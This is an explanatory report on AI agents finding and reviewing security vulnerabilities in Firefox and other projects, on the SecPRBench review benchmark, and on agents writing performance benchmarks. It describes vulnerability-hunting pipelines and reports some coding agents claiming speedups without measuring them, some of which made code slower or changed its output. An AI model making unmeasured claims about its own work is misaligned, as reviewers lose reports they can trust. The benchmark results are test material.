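Mozilla began with static review, in which models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 read high-risk parts of Firefox and reported what looked vulnerable. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (May 2026), the trials showed some promise but produced too many false alarms to be practical on a large scale. Mozilla doesn't give the false-alarm rate. The underlying problem was that a plausible report takes little effort to generate with a model but a lot of an engineer's time to disprove.

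The first big batch of real Firefox flaws came from outside Mozilla. In late 2025, Anthropic noticed that Claude Opus 4.5 was close to solving every task in CyberGym, a benchmark for reproducing known vulnerabilities, and built a harder test from past Firefox flaws. The next model, Opus 4.6, reproduced a high percentage of them. But it might have seen some of them in training, so Anthropic asked it to find new flaws in the current version of the browser.

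The search started in the JavaScript engine, the part of Firefox that runs websites' code. After 20 minutes the model reported a use-after-free, a memory error in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Three Anthropic researchers confirmed the bug and filed it with a fix that Claude had written. By then the model had found 50 more inputs that crashed the program. Mozilla asked Anthropic to send all its findings in bulk without checking each one by hand, even if it was unclear whether a crash mattered for security.

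Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 files of C++, the browser's main language, and filed 112 reports. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports 22 vulnerabilities found over two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025. The trade publication SC Media reported that the fixes went out in Firefox 148 on February 24, 2026.

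The other 90 reports described real bugs that weren't security flaws. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* says that some were the kind engineers traditionally find by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs to make it fail. Others were types of logic errors that fuzzing had never found in Firefox.

The precision of this batch was about 20% for vulnerabilities and close to 100% for bugs of any kind. At 20% precision, investigating every report from scratch would have swamped Mozilla's engineers. But the reports came with minimal test cases, the smallest inputs that trigger each bug, so an engineer could run one and see the fault.

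### Mozilla's own pipeline and the next 271

After fixing the first bugs, Mozilla built its own harness on top of the systems it already used for fuzzing. It started by using Opus 4.6 to look for sandbox escapes. Firefox runs websites in restricted processes so that a malicious page can't take over the whole browser, and a sandbox escape bypasses that restriction. Engineers first watched the agent work and adjusted its prompts. By April, Mozilla had found "dozens of additional vulnerabilities" beyond those Anthropic found, according to its *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026).

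Mozilla then ran many agents at once, each on its own temporary virtual machine and each assigned one file. Engineers chose where to look, with help from automated signals. The core instruction told the agent that there was a bug in this part of the code and asked it to find the bug and build a test case. When the agent suspects a fault, it writes and runs a test for it. It can report the fault if it appears and drop the suspicion otherwise. Findings then go through a process that removes duplicates of known bugs, rates the severity of the rest and gets fixes written, reviewed and released.

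Mozilla credits the improvement to the system's ability to create and run tests, since earlier models could only speculate about bugs. Testing also made the system easy to upgrade, because a new model could go straight into the existing pipeline. Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that was not yet public when Mozilla got access to it, found more potential bugs, wrote better tests for them and explained them more clearly.

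On April 21, 2026, Mozilla announced in *The zero-days are numbered* that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by this model. Of these, 180 were high severity, meaning that ordinary behaviour such as opening a web page could trigger them. Another 80 were moderate, meaning that the victim would have to do something unusual to trigger them, and 11 were low.

Firefox releases in April fixed 423 security bugs in total. In 2025 the usual number was between 20 and 30 a month. Mozilla splits the April total by how people found the bugs, though it gives the three middle groups only as rough thirds of 111:

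| How the bug was found | Fixes in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pipeline with Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Pipeline with Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Pipeline with other models | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

The agents therefore found about four in five. People still had to deal with the results, and over 100 contributed code to the effort.

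### The count since April

Mozilla has not published a running total of the vulnerabilities that AI has found in Firefox. In July, its *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) said only that there were "hundreds". The largest addition with a published figure came in November, when OpenAI announced that its security model GPT-6 Cyber had helped find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026). EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers also prepared repeatable tests to demonstrate the flaws and gave Mozilla suggested fixes.

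Anthropic's 22, the roughly 345 from Mozilla's pipeline in April and OpenAI's 81 add up to about 450. The true number must be higher, since this total leaves out the "dozens" from early spring and whatever Mozilla's pipeline has found since April.

Some larger published figures include Firefox flaws found by any method. stack.watch's *Mozilla Firefox Open source web browser* listed 929 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) for 2026 by mid-November, against 189 for all of 2025. Mozilla also changed how it counts. It used to group memory bugs found by its own staff under a single CVE, so three CVEs covered 316 bugs in Firefox 150. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that each bug now gets its own advisory, and warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security.

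Firefox 159, released on October 27, fixed 167 CVEs, 108 of them high severity, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). The headline of TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) mistakenly credits all 167 to OpenAI's tools, while the article itself says dozens. Some of those dozens are probably among the 81.

These counts don't show the agents' recall, because nobody knows how many flaws Firefox contains. In April, Mozilla wrote that defects are finite and that "we can finally find them all". Half a year later, GPT-6 Cyber, a model from a different company, found another 81 serious ones. Some may have entered the code in the meantime, but it would be surprising if all of them had. This is only weak evidence for using models from different developers, because GPT-6 Cyber was also newer, and a newer Claude might have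 found the same flaws.

### How much of the improvement came from running tests

Mozilla's explanation is plausible, but it changed both the method and the models between the disappointing trials and the 271, and it credits both. To separate their effects, someone would have to give Mythos Preview the same files without letting it run anything, then compare the false alarms. Mozilla hasn't published such a test. It also hasn't said how many suspicions its agents dropped, or how many findings its engineers later rejected.

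Anthropic similarly concluded from its own work that Claude does best when it can check its work with a "task verifier", a trusted tool that shows whether the agent has achieved its goal. When the agent is looking for a memory error, a crash can serve as the verifier. Besides filtering findings, the verifier lets an agent learn from a failed test and try again.

Dropping every finding that can't be reproduced can mean missing real flaws, though. Some flaws depend on timing or on conditions that are hard to set up, like the Firefox flaw that Yang and colleagues described. Mozilla's agents could sometimes create the conditions they needed. In one case the agent imitated a malicious server, and in another it altered the browser's colour picker to act as though a user had made a choice. An agent that gives up sooner will miss more real flaws, and the number of false alarms doesn't measure how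 many it missed.

### Codex Security, stage by stage

OpenAI's product started in 2025 as Aardvark, a private test version based on GPT-5, and became Codex Security in March 2026. Unlike Mozilla's pipeline, which searched existing files, it also follows a project as it changes. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes the stages:

1. **Threat model.** The agent reads the whole project and writes a description of what the system does and what it has to protect.
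2. **Search.** It examines each new commit (a saved set of changes) against the threat model and the rest of the code. When a customer first connects a project, it also goes through the history.
3. **Validation.** It tries to trigger each suspected flaw in a sandbox, and records the steps it took.
4. **Patch.** OpenAI's coding agent Codex writes a fix, the security agent scans it, and a person decides whether to turn it into a pull request.

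In the March version, users can edit the threat model to correct the agent if it misunderstands what a project is for. The agent also learns from changes users make to a finding's severity.

OpenAI says in its product documentation, *Codex Security*, that the agent validates "high-signal issues" before showing them, and in its March announcement that validation happens "where possible". If the customer provides an environment set up for the project, the agent can test against the running system, which OpenAI expects to reduce false alarms. Many projects need databases, passwords or outside services to run, so the agent may well report a finding that it hasn't successfully tested.

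The patch stage is also a small example of AI reviewing AI-written code. OpenAI makes both the AI that writes the patch and the AI that reviews it, and doesn't report how often the scan finds a problem in a patch.

### The beta figures

OpenAI reported that the original Aardvark found 92% of the vulnerabilities that OpenAI already knew about or had planted in a set of "golden" repositories. It did not say how many vulnerabilities there were or what share of Aardvark's reports were correct. OpenAI chose the repositories, and planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Yang and colleagues included Codex Security in their independent test.

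The later figures come from customers' code. OpenAI says Codex Security scanned more than 1.2 million commits in 30 days and identified 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. That is about one serious finding per 106 commits. OpenAI cites the low rate of critical findings, under 0.1% of commits, as a sign that the product produces little noise. But the rate could be low because the code is good or because the scanner misses most problems, and the 792 could include many false alarms. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the findings customers confirmed.

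OpenAI also says that false positive rates fell by more than 50% during the beta. This improvement is hard to judge without the starting rate. If 90 of every 100 reports were wrong at first, halving the rate still leaves a security team checking 45 false reports. If ten were wrong at first, it leaves five, which most teams would be happy with.

It also isn't entirely clear what the false-alarm rate measures. It most naturally means the share of reports that are wrong. If it were the share of harmless commits that get flagged, even a drop from 1% to 0.5% would leave about 6,000 false alarms in 1.2 million commits. A scanner can always reduce false alarms by reporting only its highest-confidence findings, but it would then miss more real vulnerabilities. To rule that out, OpenAI would have to publish recall from before and after the change.

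OpenAI also says that it cut findings with exaggerated severity by more than 90%, again without giving a starting point, and that "noise" fell by 84% in one project, which may have been the best case. These figures make it likely that the product improved during the beta, but they don't show how good it is.

OpenAI adds human review to automatic validation when it reports flaws to other people. In *Patch the Planet* (2026), its programme for open-source projects run with the security company Trail of Bits, security engineers review the findings first so that maintainers don't have to sort through them.

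### What a run can and can't confirm

Running the code works best when the fault produces behavior that would be wrong in any program. Memory errors are the clearest case. Mozilla uses AddressSanitizer, a tool that reports when a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. No program should use memory it has already freed, so nobody has to decide what Firefox was supposed to do. Crashes are nearly as clear, although a crash may not affect security, as was true of many of the 90 other bugs Anthropic found.

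Even a confirmed memory error may be hard to use in an attack. Mozilla rates such bugs high severity from the symptoms alone and generally doesn't check whether an attack would work, because it would rather spend the time on fixes. In a separate test by Anthropic, Opus 4.6 turned its Firefox findings into a working attack in only two cases out of several hundred attempts, and only with some of the browser's protections switched off, though models have improved since. In these accounts, "confirmed" usually means that the fault occurs, and a person or a rule judges whether it is dangerous.

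A missing permission check doesn't cause a crash or an error, because the server is running its code as written. On the invoice page that lets any customer download any invoice, an agent can sign in as one customer, request another's invoice and receive it. The test proves that the agent got the file, but that is a flaw only because invoices are meant to be private. It may be less obvious whether a user's profile or a shared report should be private, and then the agent has to work out the rule from the documentation or the surrounding code. If it gets the rule wrong, its test will "confirm" a flaw that doesn't exist. This is why the threat model is so important in Codex Security. A mistake in it can go undetected in the sandbox, because the test checks the code against the same mistaken rule.

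Faulty logic is similar. One of the bugs that Mozilla made public involved no memory error. The restricted part of the browser could send any image to the trusted part, which would decode it. An ordinary image would cause no harm, but the trusted part was handling data from an untrusted source. To exploit this, an attacker would still need a second, hypothetical flaw in the decoder. Mozilla notes that finding the bug took reasoning about trust that is difficult to automate.

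Agents can find flaws of this sort, but running a test adds less evidence that the flaws are real. Of the 15 examples OpenAI lists from open-source projects, seven are memory errors. Most of the others concern access or missing safeguards, such as a way around two-factor login and a session that stays valid after a password change. OpenAI doesn't say which of the 15 its agent confirmed in the sandbox and which a person judged by reading the code.

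Fixes raise the same difficulty. Anthropic checks a proposed patch by retrying the original trigger and running the project's tests, but it warns that a patch that passes both may still not be ready to merge. Retrying the trigger is a fairly strong test of a fix for a crash, but a patch for a missing permission check might block only the request the agent tried and leave a similar one open.

### Mostly human-written code

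People wrote most of Firefox. Mozilla refers to "decades of C++ code", and the bugs it made public include one that was 15 years old and one that was 20, both much older than coding agents. The Firefox results are strong evidence that agents can find serious flaws that experts and years of fuzzing had missed, but they don't show how well agents review code that other agents wrote. OpenAI's beta figures don't show this either, because OpenAI doesn't say how much of the code in the 1.2 million commits was written by AI.

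One reason to expect a difference is that the SusVibes tasks are in Python, which manages memory for the programmer, while the Firefox pipeline was at its best with memory errors in C++. Another is that many of the flaws in the SusVibes tasks are missing safeguards, which are hard to confirm by running the code. Mozilla also argues that people can in principle find every flaw in Firefox, because its developers built it in separate parts that a person can reason about. It warns in a footnote that code written with more AI could grow beyond human understanding, and that bugs might then become more complex at least as fast as agents get better at finding them.

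## Whether agents catch vulnerabilities before a change is merged: SecPRBench

The strongest models identify the flaw in about three-quarters of the changes they review that introduced a vulnerability. Yang and colleagues measured this in October 2026 with SecPRBench, a benchmark of 265 real changes from nine open-source projects. The reviewer gets a single proposed change and must identify what is wrong with it before anyone merges it, whereas Mozilla's agents searched code already in use.

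### Real changes with known flaws

Yang and colleagues built SecPRBench from the changes in which developers originally introduced security flaws, including the unrelated edits. Other benchmarks for security review usually create a faulty change by undoing all or part of a later fix, so the diff consists mainly of lines relevant to the flaw. The team started from over 7,000 records of security problems and kept 265 flaws that developers fixed between January 2025 and June 2026. The projects include Firefox, V8 (the JavaScript engine in Chrome), the database SQLite and the encryption library OpenSSL.

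Security records usually identify the fix for a vulnerability but not the change that introduced it, so SecPRBench used an agent to trace each one back through the project's history. Because such tracing is unreliable, in most cases the team also ran the same triggering input on the code before the change, after it, and with the fix added. They accepted the agent's answer only if the failure occurred after the change but not in the other two versions. Automatic checks settled 217 cases, and people decided the other 48, including some vulnerabilities that depend on timing.

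Each case has two review tasks. In the first, the agent gets the original diff, the commit message (the author's short description of the change) and the rest of the project's code, but no description of the flaw. In the second, it reviews the same change with the later repair added. The median faulty change touches four files and 173 lines. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research which found that a change's description can sway an AI reviewer's judgement.

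The code is all systems software in C, C++ and Rust, and people wrote most of it. Like the Firefox results, these results are therefore only indirect evidence about reviewing agent-written code.

### Why the right line isn't enough

One case comes from Wasmtime, which runs code in the portable WebAssembly format. A WebAssembly program can keep tables, which are numbered lists of references, and the table.fill instruction fills part of a table with one value. A program can import tables as well as define its own, so its tables can be numbered either by counting all of them or by counting only the ones it defines.

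The change under review made the code behind table.fill expect the second numbering. According to *CVE-2026-34946 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, the developers forgot to update Winch, one of Wasmtime's compilers, so it used the wrong numbering.

Suppose a program imports one table and defines two. Winch includes the imported table in its numbering, which starts from zero, so the program's own tables are 1 and 2. The new code counts only the program's own tables, so they are 0 and 1. When Winch passes 1 for the first of these tables, the new code fills the second. When Winch passes 2, no such table exists and Wasmtime crashes, so a customer allowed to run programs on a shared server could bring the service down.

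The faulty call in Winch isn't in the diff because the developers failed to update it. A reviewer might still warn that the number passed in that call could be out of range. Yang and colleagues give no credit for this warning, although it is about the right line. A developer who acted on it might add a range check, which wouldn't help when both numbers exist and the program fills the wrong table. To get credit, the reviewer has to connect the new numbering with the caller that still uses the old one.

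### Results for the eight models

| Model | Flaws found (of 265) | Recall | Findings per faulty change | Estimated cost per review | Minutes per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 207 | 78.1% | 3.1 | $3.20 | 12.6 |
| GPT-6 sol | 202 | 76.2% | 3.1 | $0.60 | 3.3 |
| GLM 5.3 | 198 | 74.7% | 3.6 | $4.99 | 20.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 196 | 74.0% | 2.6 | $0.44 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 157 | 59.2% | 2.2 | $0.83 | 5.5 |
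| GPT-5.6 sol | 148 | 55.8% | 1.7 | $0.74 | 2.7 |
| GPT-6 luna | 147 | 55.5% | 1.6 | $0.02 | 2.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 86 | 32.5% | 2.2 | $3.33 | 11.5 |

Each model reviewed each change only once, and the differences among the top four are small enough to be chance, so a second run could easily reorder them. The gap between those four and the rest is too large to be chance. A higher price did not reliably mean better reviews. Opus 5.5 found almost as many flaws as GLM 5.3 for about an eleventh of the price, and GPT-6 luna matched GPT-5.6 sol for two cents a review.

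The three GPT models ran in Codex CLI and the other five in Claude Code. The Codex prompt limited findings to files in the diff, while the Claude Code prompt included an instruction to report every plausible failure. Comparisons between the two groups therefore partly reflect these differences in tool and prompt.

For each model, Yang and colleagues sorted the flaws by how many of the other seven models found them. On easy flaws, which six or seven others found, every model except MiniMax M3 found at least 90%. On contested flaws, which only one to three others found, the top four models still found 48% to 57%, the next three found 10% to 19%, and MiniMax M3 found 5%. A cheap reviewer may therefore look almost as good as an expensive one until it has to find a difficult flaw. Newer models are closing this gap quickly. In the same harness, GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 sol had missed,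 and missed only four that the older model had found.

Recall also varied by type of flaw, averaging 73.1% for memory errors and 51.5% for logic errors. About a third of the logic errors are in V8, the hardest project, but every model also did worse on logic errors than on memory errors in the other projects. Recall was 69.6% for flaws involving one file and 38.5% for those involving five or more. The missing safeguards common in SusVibes are closer to logic errors than to memory errors, so the logic-error figures are probably the better guide for agent-written web code.

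The models may have seen some of the public fixes in training. Four of the five models that could be compared this way had somewhat lower recall on flaws fixed after their training data ended, but the differences could be due to chance.

### Right file, wrong diagnosis

The eight models together missed a known flaw 779 times. In 68% of these misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but described the wrong problem. About half of these wrong diagnoses also named the right function. In 22% of the misses the agent reported nothing, and in 9% it reported problems only in other files. The agent almost always opened the right file, but this took little skill because the diff nearly always includes that file.

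An agent can come close to the right diagnosis and still be wrong, as happened with a nine-line change to curl, a program for transferring data. The change left a request pointing to memory that curl releases when the connection closes, so curl might use that memory after releasing it. All eight agents reported a problem in the changed file. Four of them described a leak, in which the program never releases the memory, and the three GPT models described a logic error. GLM 5.3 even noted that the connection owned the memory, but concluded that this was a leak and only a possible future hazard.

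A developer who fixes the leak may think the problem is solved and merge the change. But a wrong diagnosis can still lead a careful developer to the right function, where they may notice the real flaw. The benchmark gives no credit for that, so its recall figures may understate how much the reviews would help an expert.

Counting such near misses as successes would make the results meaningless, though. If any finding in the right file counted, the agents would be credited with detecting the flaw in 74.9% of the repaired changes, where it no longer exists. Under the stricter standard, they detected it in 63.3% of the faulty changes.

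CodeRabbit, a commercial reviewer, has the same weakness. In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave it 31 pull requests with known vulnerabilities. It raised security objections serious enough to block 24 of them, but identified the actual flaw in only 16. It identified none of the seven flaws for which the evidence lay outside the changed files, as in the Wasmtime example. Of the 14 changes where the flaw was a missing safeguard, it blocked nine and gave the right reason for three. *VulContextBench* (2026) also reports that agents find the security-critical code while exploring a project and then fail to report it.

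*Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) tested three older models on 40 pull requests that had introduced vulnerabilities at Airbnb. GPT-5.5 found 52.5% of the flaws, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 32.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 found 17.5%. In at least 74% of each model's misses, the agent reported no security problem at all, rather than misdiagnosing the flaw. On 12 of the 40 changes, Opus 4.7 returned an empty report without opening any files.

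The prompts probably explain much of this contrast. Airbnb instructed the agent to leave out any finding it was less than 70% confident in, and to prefer missing a theoretical issue to raising a false alarm. A model with only a vague indication of a problem will tend to report nothing under those instructions, but to give a wrong diagnosis under SecPRBench's more permissive prompt. The models and the code also differed, so this explanation is untested.

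### The judge is one of the tested models

The count of wrong diagnoses depends on an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output. The judge is Claude Opus 5.5, which is also one of the eight reviewers. Before looking at an agent's findings, it lists three to six conditions that distinguish the known flaw from similar bugs. It then checks whether any finding meets them and whether the flaw is present in the code under review.

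Opus 5.5 showed little sign of favouring itself as judge. Yang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same reports, and the two models agreed on 96.9% of the 2,143 that contained findings. When Opus replaced Sonnet as judge, Opus 5.5 gained credit as a reviewer for finding four flaws and lost credit for three, a net gain of one. GPT-6 sol had a net gain of eight. However, both judges are Anthropic models, so the comparison can't rule out a bias they share.

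The team also checked 50 verdicts by hand, with help from a language model. They sided with Opus in all 25 randomly chosen cases where the judges agreed, and in 21 of 25 chosen cases where the judges disagreed. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because even 25 correct verdicts out of 25 are compatible with an error rate of about 11%. Nobody rechecked the wrong diagnoses as a group. If the judge was too strict about wording, some of them were correct findings, and both the recall figures and the 68% would need adjusting. Airbnb's results have weaker support, since the judge was GPT-5.5, the model that scored highest, and nobody measured whether it favoured its own findings.

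### Findings on repaired code

The judge never credited a finding on a repaired change, because the scoring rule gives credit only if the flaw is still in the code. An agent that wrongly reported the repaired flaw would also have received a "no", so this result doesn't measure false alarms.

Opus 5.5 reported at least one finding on 85% of the repaired changes, and GLM 5.3 did so on 97%. Yang and colleagues did not check how many of these findings were real flaws of another kind. They did find a hint that agents notice repairs. When an agent's only finding on the faulty version was correct, it reported nothing on the repaired version 44% of the time, compared with 16% when that finding was wrong.

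SecPRBench gives no precision figure, which matters most in everyday use, where most changes contain no vulnerability. If Opus 5.5 reported as many findings on ordinary changes as it did on the repaired ones, a team would have to read about 220 findings per 100 changes. Reading only the first finding in each report would save time, but even on the faulty changes, the first finding was the right one only about half the time.

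A ranking that counted precision might look quite different. In the *Security Benchmark* from Appen, a company that sells AI training data, none of the five models with the highest recall was among the five with the highest average F1.

### Two security harnesses

Yang and colleagues also tested two harnesses built for security work, each against the same model in a general-purpose harness.

| Model and harness | Recall | Findings per faulty change | Cost per review |
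|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 sol in Codex CLI | 55.8% | 1.7 | $0.74 |
| GPT-5.6 sol with Codex Security | 47.5% | 1.2 | $3.74 |
| Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 73.8% | 2.5 | $0.35 |
| Opus 5.5 in Defending Code | 81.5% | 8.4 | $3.65 |

The costs are averages for GPT-5.6 sol and medians for Opus 5.5. The Opus rows cover only the 260 changes for which Defending Code, Anthropic's reference harness for finding vulnerabilities, completed both reviews. If the other five changes count as misses, its recall is 80.0%.

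Codex Security lowered recall by 8.3 points at five times the cost, mostly because it often returned an empty report. GPT-5.6 sol found 31 flaws only without Codex Security, and the report was empty for 21 of those. Codex Security found nine flaws that the model had missed on its own. It scanned the diff, which OpenAI's *Review code changes for security* describes as covering the changed files and the code that directly supports them. The scan's rules forbade long builds and tests, so the result doesn't test the sandbox validation that OpenAI advertises. The empty reports may also have spared users some false alarms, but SecPRBench can't show this.

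Defending Code raised recall by 7.7 points at about ten times the cost. It found 31 flaws that Opus 5.5 running in Claude Code missed, but missed 11 that Opus found. It was the only set-up to find all ten flaws that involve several parts of a program acting at once. None of the eight models found more than six of these in a general-purpose harness.

Defending Code detected more flaws than Claude Code largely because it reported more findings. Over the 260 changes, it produced about 1,500 more findings and detected 20 more known flaws, or roughly 77 extra findings for each extra flaw. A team that can check findings automatically may accept that, but few developers would read them all.

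Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026) suggests why one harness might raise recall while another lowers it. It recommends using one agent to find as many suspected flaws as possible and a separate agent to filter out the false ones, because Anthropic saw agents that did both jobs discard real vulnerabilities. Codex Security's empty reports are consistent with this explanation, but the two harnesses differ in too many ways for the comparison to confirm it. Replacing GPT-5.6 sol with the newer GPT-6 sol helped more than either harness, raising recall by 20.4 points and slightly reducing the cost.

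### The 23 flaws that every model missed

Combining models helps at first, but adding more than three finds few additional flaws. The top three together found 238 flaws. Adding Opus 5.5 brought the total to 241, and the other four models together added one more. All eight missed the remaining 23.

If the models' errors were independent, the chance that all eight miss a given flaw would be the product of their miss rates:

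0.219 × 0.238 × 0.253 × 0.260 × 0.408 × 0.442 × 0.445 × 0.675 ≈ 0.000185

Over 265 flaws, this predicts 0.05 joint misses. The actual number is more than 400 times as high, so the errors are strongly correlated.

Some flaws are hard for every reviewer, as in the proof by Littlewood and colleagues, so models can miss the same ones even if they haven't learned the same bad habits from similar training data. Suppose 26 of the 265 flaws are so hard that each model has a 2% chance of finding any given one. Even if the models' errors on each of those flaws are independent, all eight will miss the same 22 or so. Shared training could also contribute, as could mistakes by the judge or reference explanations that are too hard to match. These data can't separate the causes.

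Thirteen of the 23 flaws are logic errors, and nine are in V8. For nearly all of them, at least four of the models reported findings, so the agents were again reporting problems other than the known flaw. Defending Code, using Opus 5.5, completed reviews of 22 of the 23 and found six. The same model had missed all six in Claude Code. This shows that the model was able to find at least those six flaws and that their reference explanations could be matched. But each successful report contained between 14 and 32 findings, so a developer would have had to pick out the right one.

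Models can miss the same flaws and still differ greatly in what they report. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a study by the company Echo in which three models searched three open-source projects. After filtering, 121 potential issues remained, and all three models had found only one of them. Little overlap is expected when each model finds only a small share of the flaws, and nobody knows how many flaws those projects contain. In SecPRBench, by contrast, every model examined the same short diff for a flaw that was known to be present.

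Models also miss some of the same flaws because they lack information. At Airbnb, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri found that all three models consistently missed flaws in outside software packages, which an agent can recognise only by looking up the package's version in a vulnerability database. The models also missed leaks of data fields that the company treats as internal, because nothing in the code marked the fields that way. For these flaws, giving the reviewer access to the database or the company's data rules would probably help more than adding another model.

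## Agents that write and run performance benchmarks

Coding agents have become good at making working programs faster, but there is little evidence on how often they notice that another agent's change has made a program slower. In principle, anyone can easily check a claim about speed by timing the old and new code, but agents often skip this step. *Below the Stopwatch* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,343 agent-written pull requests meant to make software faster or lighter. In 57.3% of them, the agent supported its claim with reasoning alone or not at all. Of the 82 changes whose measurements the team has analysed so far, 32 made the code faster, 22 made it slower and 28 made no clear difference.

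### From workload to comparison

A performance check starts with a workload, the job the program does while someone times it. The invoice page described earlier runs a separate database query for every invoice, so the reviewer should load an account with 5,000 invoices, not three.

The reviewer next profiles the program with a tool that records how long each part takes. If database queries take 95% of the time and page layout takes 5%, even an instant layout would save only 5%. The reviewer then writes a benchmark (here, a script that times repeated runs of the workload) and runs it on the code before and after the change.

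Finally, the reviewer checks that the outputs still match, because a change can speed up a page by leaving out results, such as showing only the first 100 invoices. Of the 82 changes that Sehgal and colleagues analysed, 42 changed the output, though some of the differences were harmless, such as a reworded error message. Checks on numerical programs need some tolerance, because adding the same numbers in another order can change the rounding. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) requires whole numbers to match exactly but allows small differences in decimals.

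Benchmark timings can easily mislead. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which trivial details, such as the order in which a build tool joined the parts of a program, could turn an apparent speedup into a slowdown. In another study it cites, researchers using cloud machines could detect a 10% slowdown only by running both versions on the same machine in random order.

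In every round, Sehgal and colleagues ran the old version, the new version and the old version again, so that a gradual change in the machine would affect all three. Comparing the old version with itself showed how much the times varied when the code was the same. For the changes they kept, this difference was at most 3.5%. They counted a change as faster only if the median time fell by at least 5% and every run of the new version beat every run of the old one.

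### Why five runs can miss a 3% slowdown

Suppose a program takes 10 seconds on average, and a change raises this to 10.3 seconds. Individual runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds, so about two-thirds of them fall within 0.4 seconds of the average. A reviewer times each version n times and compares the two averages. The random error in the difference (its standard error) is

0.4 × √(2/n) seconds

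With five runs of each version this is 0.25 seconds, nearly as large as the slowdown itself. A standard statistical test (a two-sided t-test at the 5% level) gives these results:

| Runs of each version | Standard error | Difference needed for significance | Chance of detecting the 3% slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 s | 0.58 s | 18% |
| 30 | 0.10 s | 0.21 s | about 80% |
| 100 | 0.06 s | 0.11 s | over 99.9% |

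With five runs, the reviewer will probably find no significant difference, and about 12% of the time the slower version will have the better average. A hundred runs of each version would take 34 minutes, which an agent can easily spend. But the number of runs needed grows with the square of the precision, so detecting a 1.5% slowdown as reliably would take four times as many. Small slowdowns are worth catching because they compound. Five changes that each slow a program by 3% make it 16% slower in total.

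More runs don't help if the comparison is biased. If the reviewer times the old version first and another job starts on the machine halfway through the benchmark, 100 runs will make the reviewer very confident in a wrong answer.

Small differences in speed have been hard to measure reliably even in published benchmarks. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) re-ran the human optimisations that three benchmarks use as reference solutions on four types of cloud machine. In *SWE-Perf* (2025), the median reference solution changed the running time by 0.03%, while repeated measurements of the same task typically varied by 1.4 percentage points. Only 11 of its 140 reference solutions met the benchmark's own standard in every replay. In *SWE-fficiency* (2025), 411 of 498 did, because the median reference solution cut the running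 time by 56%.

### Accelerate Bench

*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Tencent, is the most recent broad test of optimisation. Its 32 tasks are adapted from scientific software and student supercomputing competitions. In each, the agent gets a working program and has eight hours to make it faster. It can change the algorithm, the build settings or the outside libraries. The agent can see from a public test whether its program is correct and how long it takes. Afterwards, a private test runs the final version on inputs the agent hasn't seen, many of them larger.

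The baseline is the running time of the program as supplied. For a correct program, the score is the share of that time saved:

1 − new time ÷ old time

A program that runs twice as fast scores 50%, and one that runs ten times as fast scores 90%. Incorrect programs score zero, and so do correct ones that are no faster. An agent's overall score is its average over the 32 tasks. These are some of the 16 agents tested:

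| Model | Average score | Tasks at least 1.25 times faster | Tasks at least twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.4% | 32 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.4% | 27 | 22 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 49.2% | 25 | 16 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.2% | 24 | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 42.5% | 22 | 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 37.9% | 24 | 8 |
| Grok 4.6 | 33.9% | 16 | 11 |
| Hy3 | 25.5% | 12 | 9 |

Opus 5.5 would have scored 65.6% if three tasks on which Anthropic's safety system stopped it were excluded. Gaps of a few points mean little, because the scores come from one attempt per task, and scores from repeated attempts by two of the agents varied by a few points. The GPT models ran in Codex and the rest in Claude Code, so the harness may also explain part of the difference between their scores.

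Of the agents' 512 programs, 472 were correct, but 126 of those were less than 1.25 times faster than the original. GPT-6.1 Terra got all 32 of its programs right but scored below Kimi K3, which got 28 right. Passing the correctness tests is therefore almost no indication of whether an optimisation worked.

A program that has become slower scores zero, the same as one that hasn't changed, so a reviewer can't tell from the scores how often the agents introduced regressions. The scores also don't show that agents outperform experts, because some of the supplied programs had plenty of room for improvement. Liu and colleagues later fixed problems with the tests and timing in the benchmark's first version and keep its results separate, so there is no series of comparable scores to show progress.

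### Catching up with human experts

*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares agents with human experts on 102 optimisations that developers had made in ten well-known code projects. The agent receives the code from just before the improvement, along with a performance test. It succeeds if its version is correct and achieves at least 95% of the developer's speedup.

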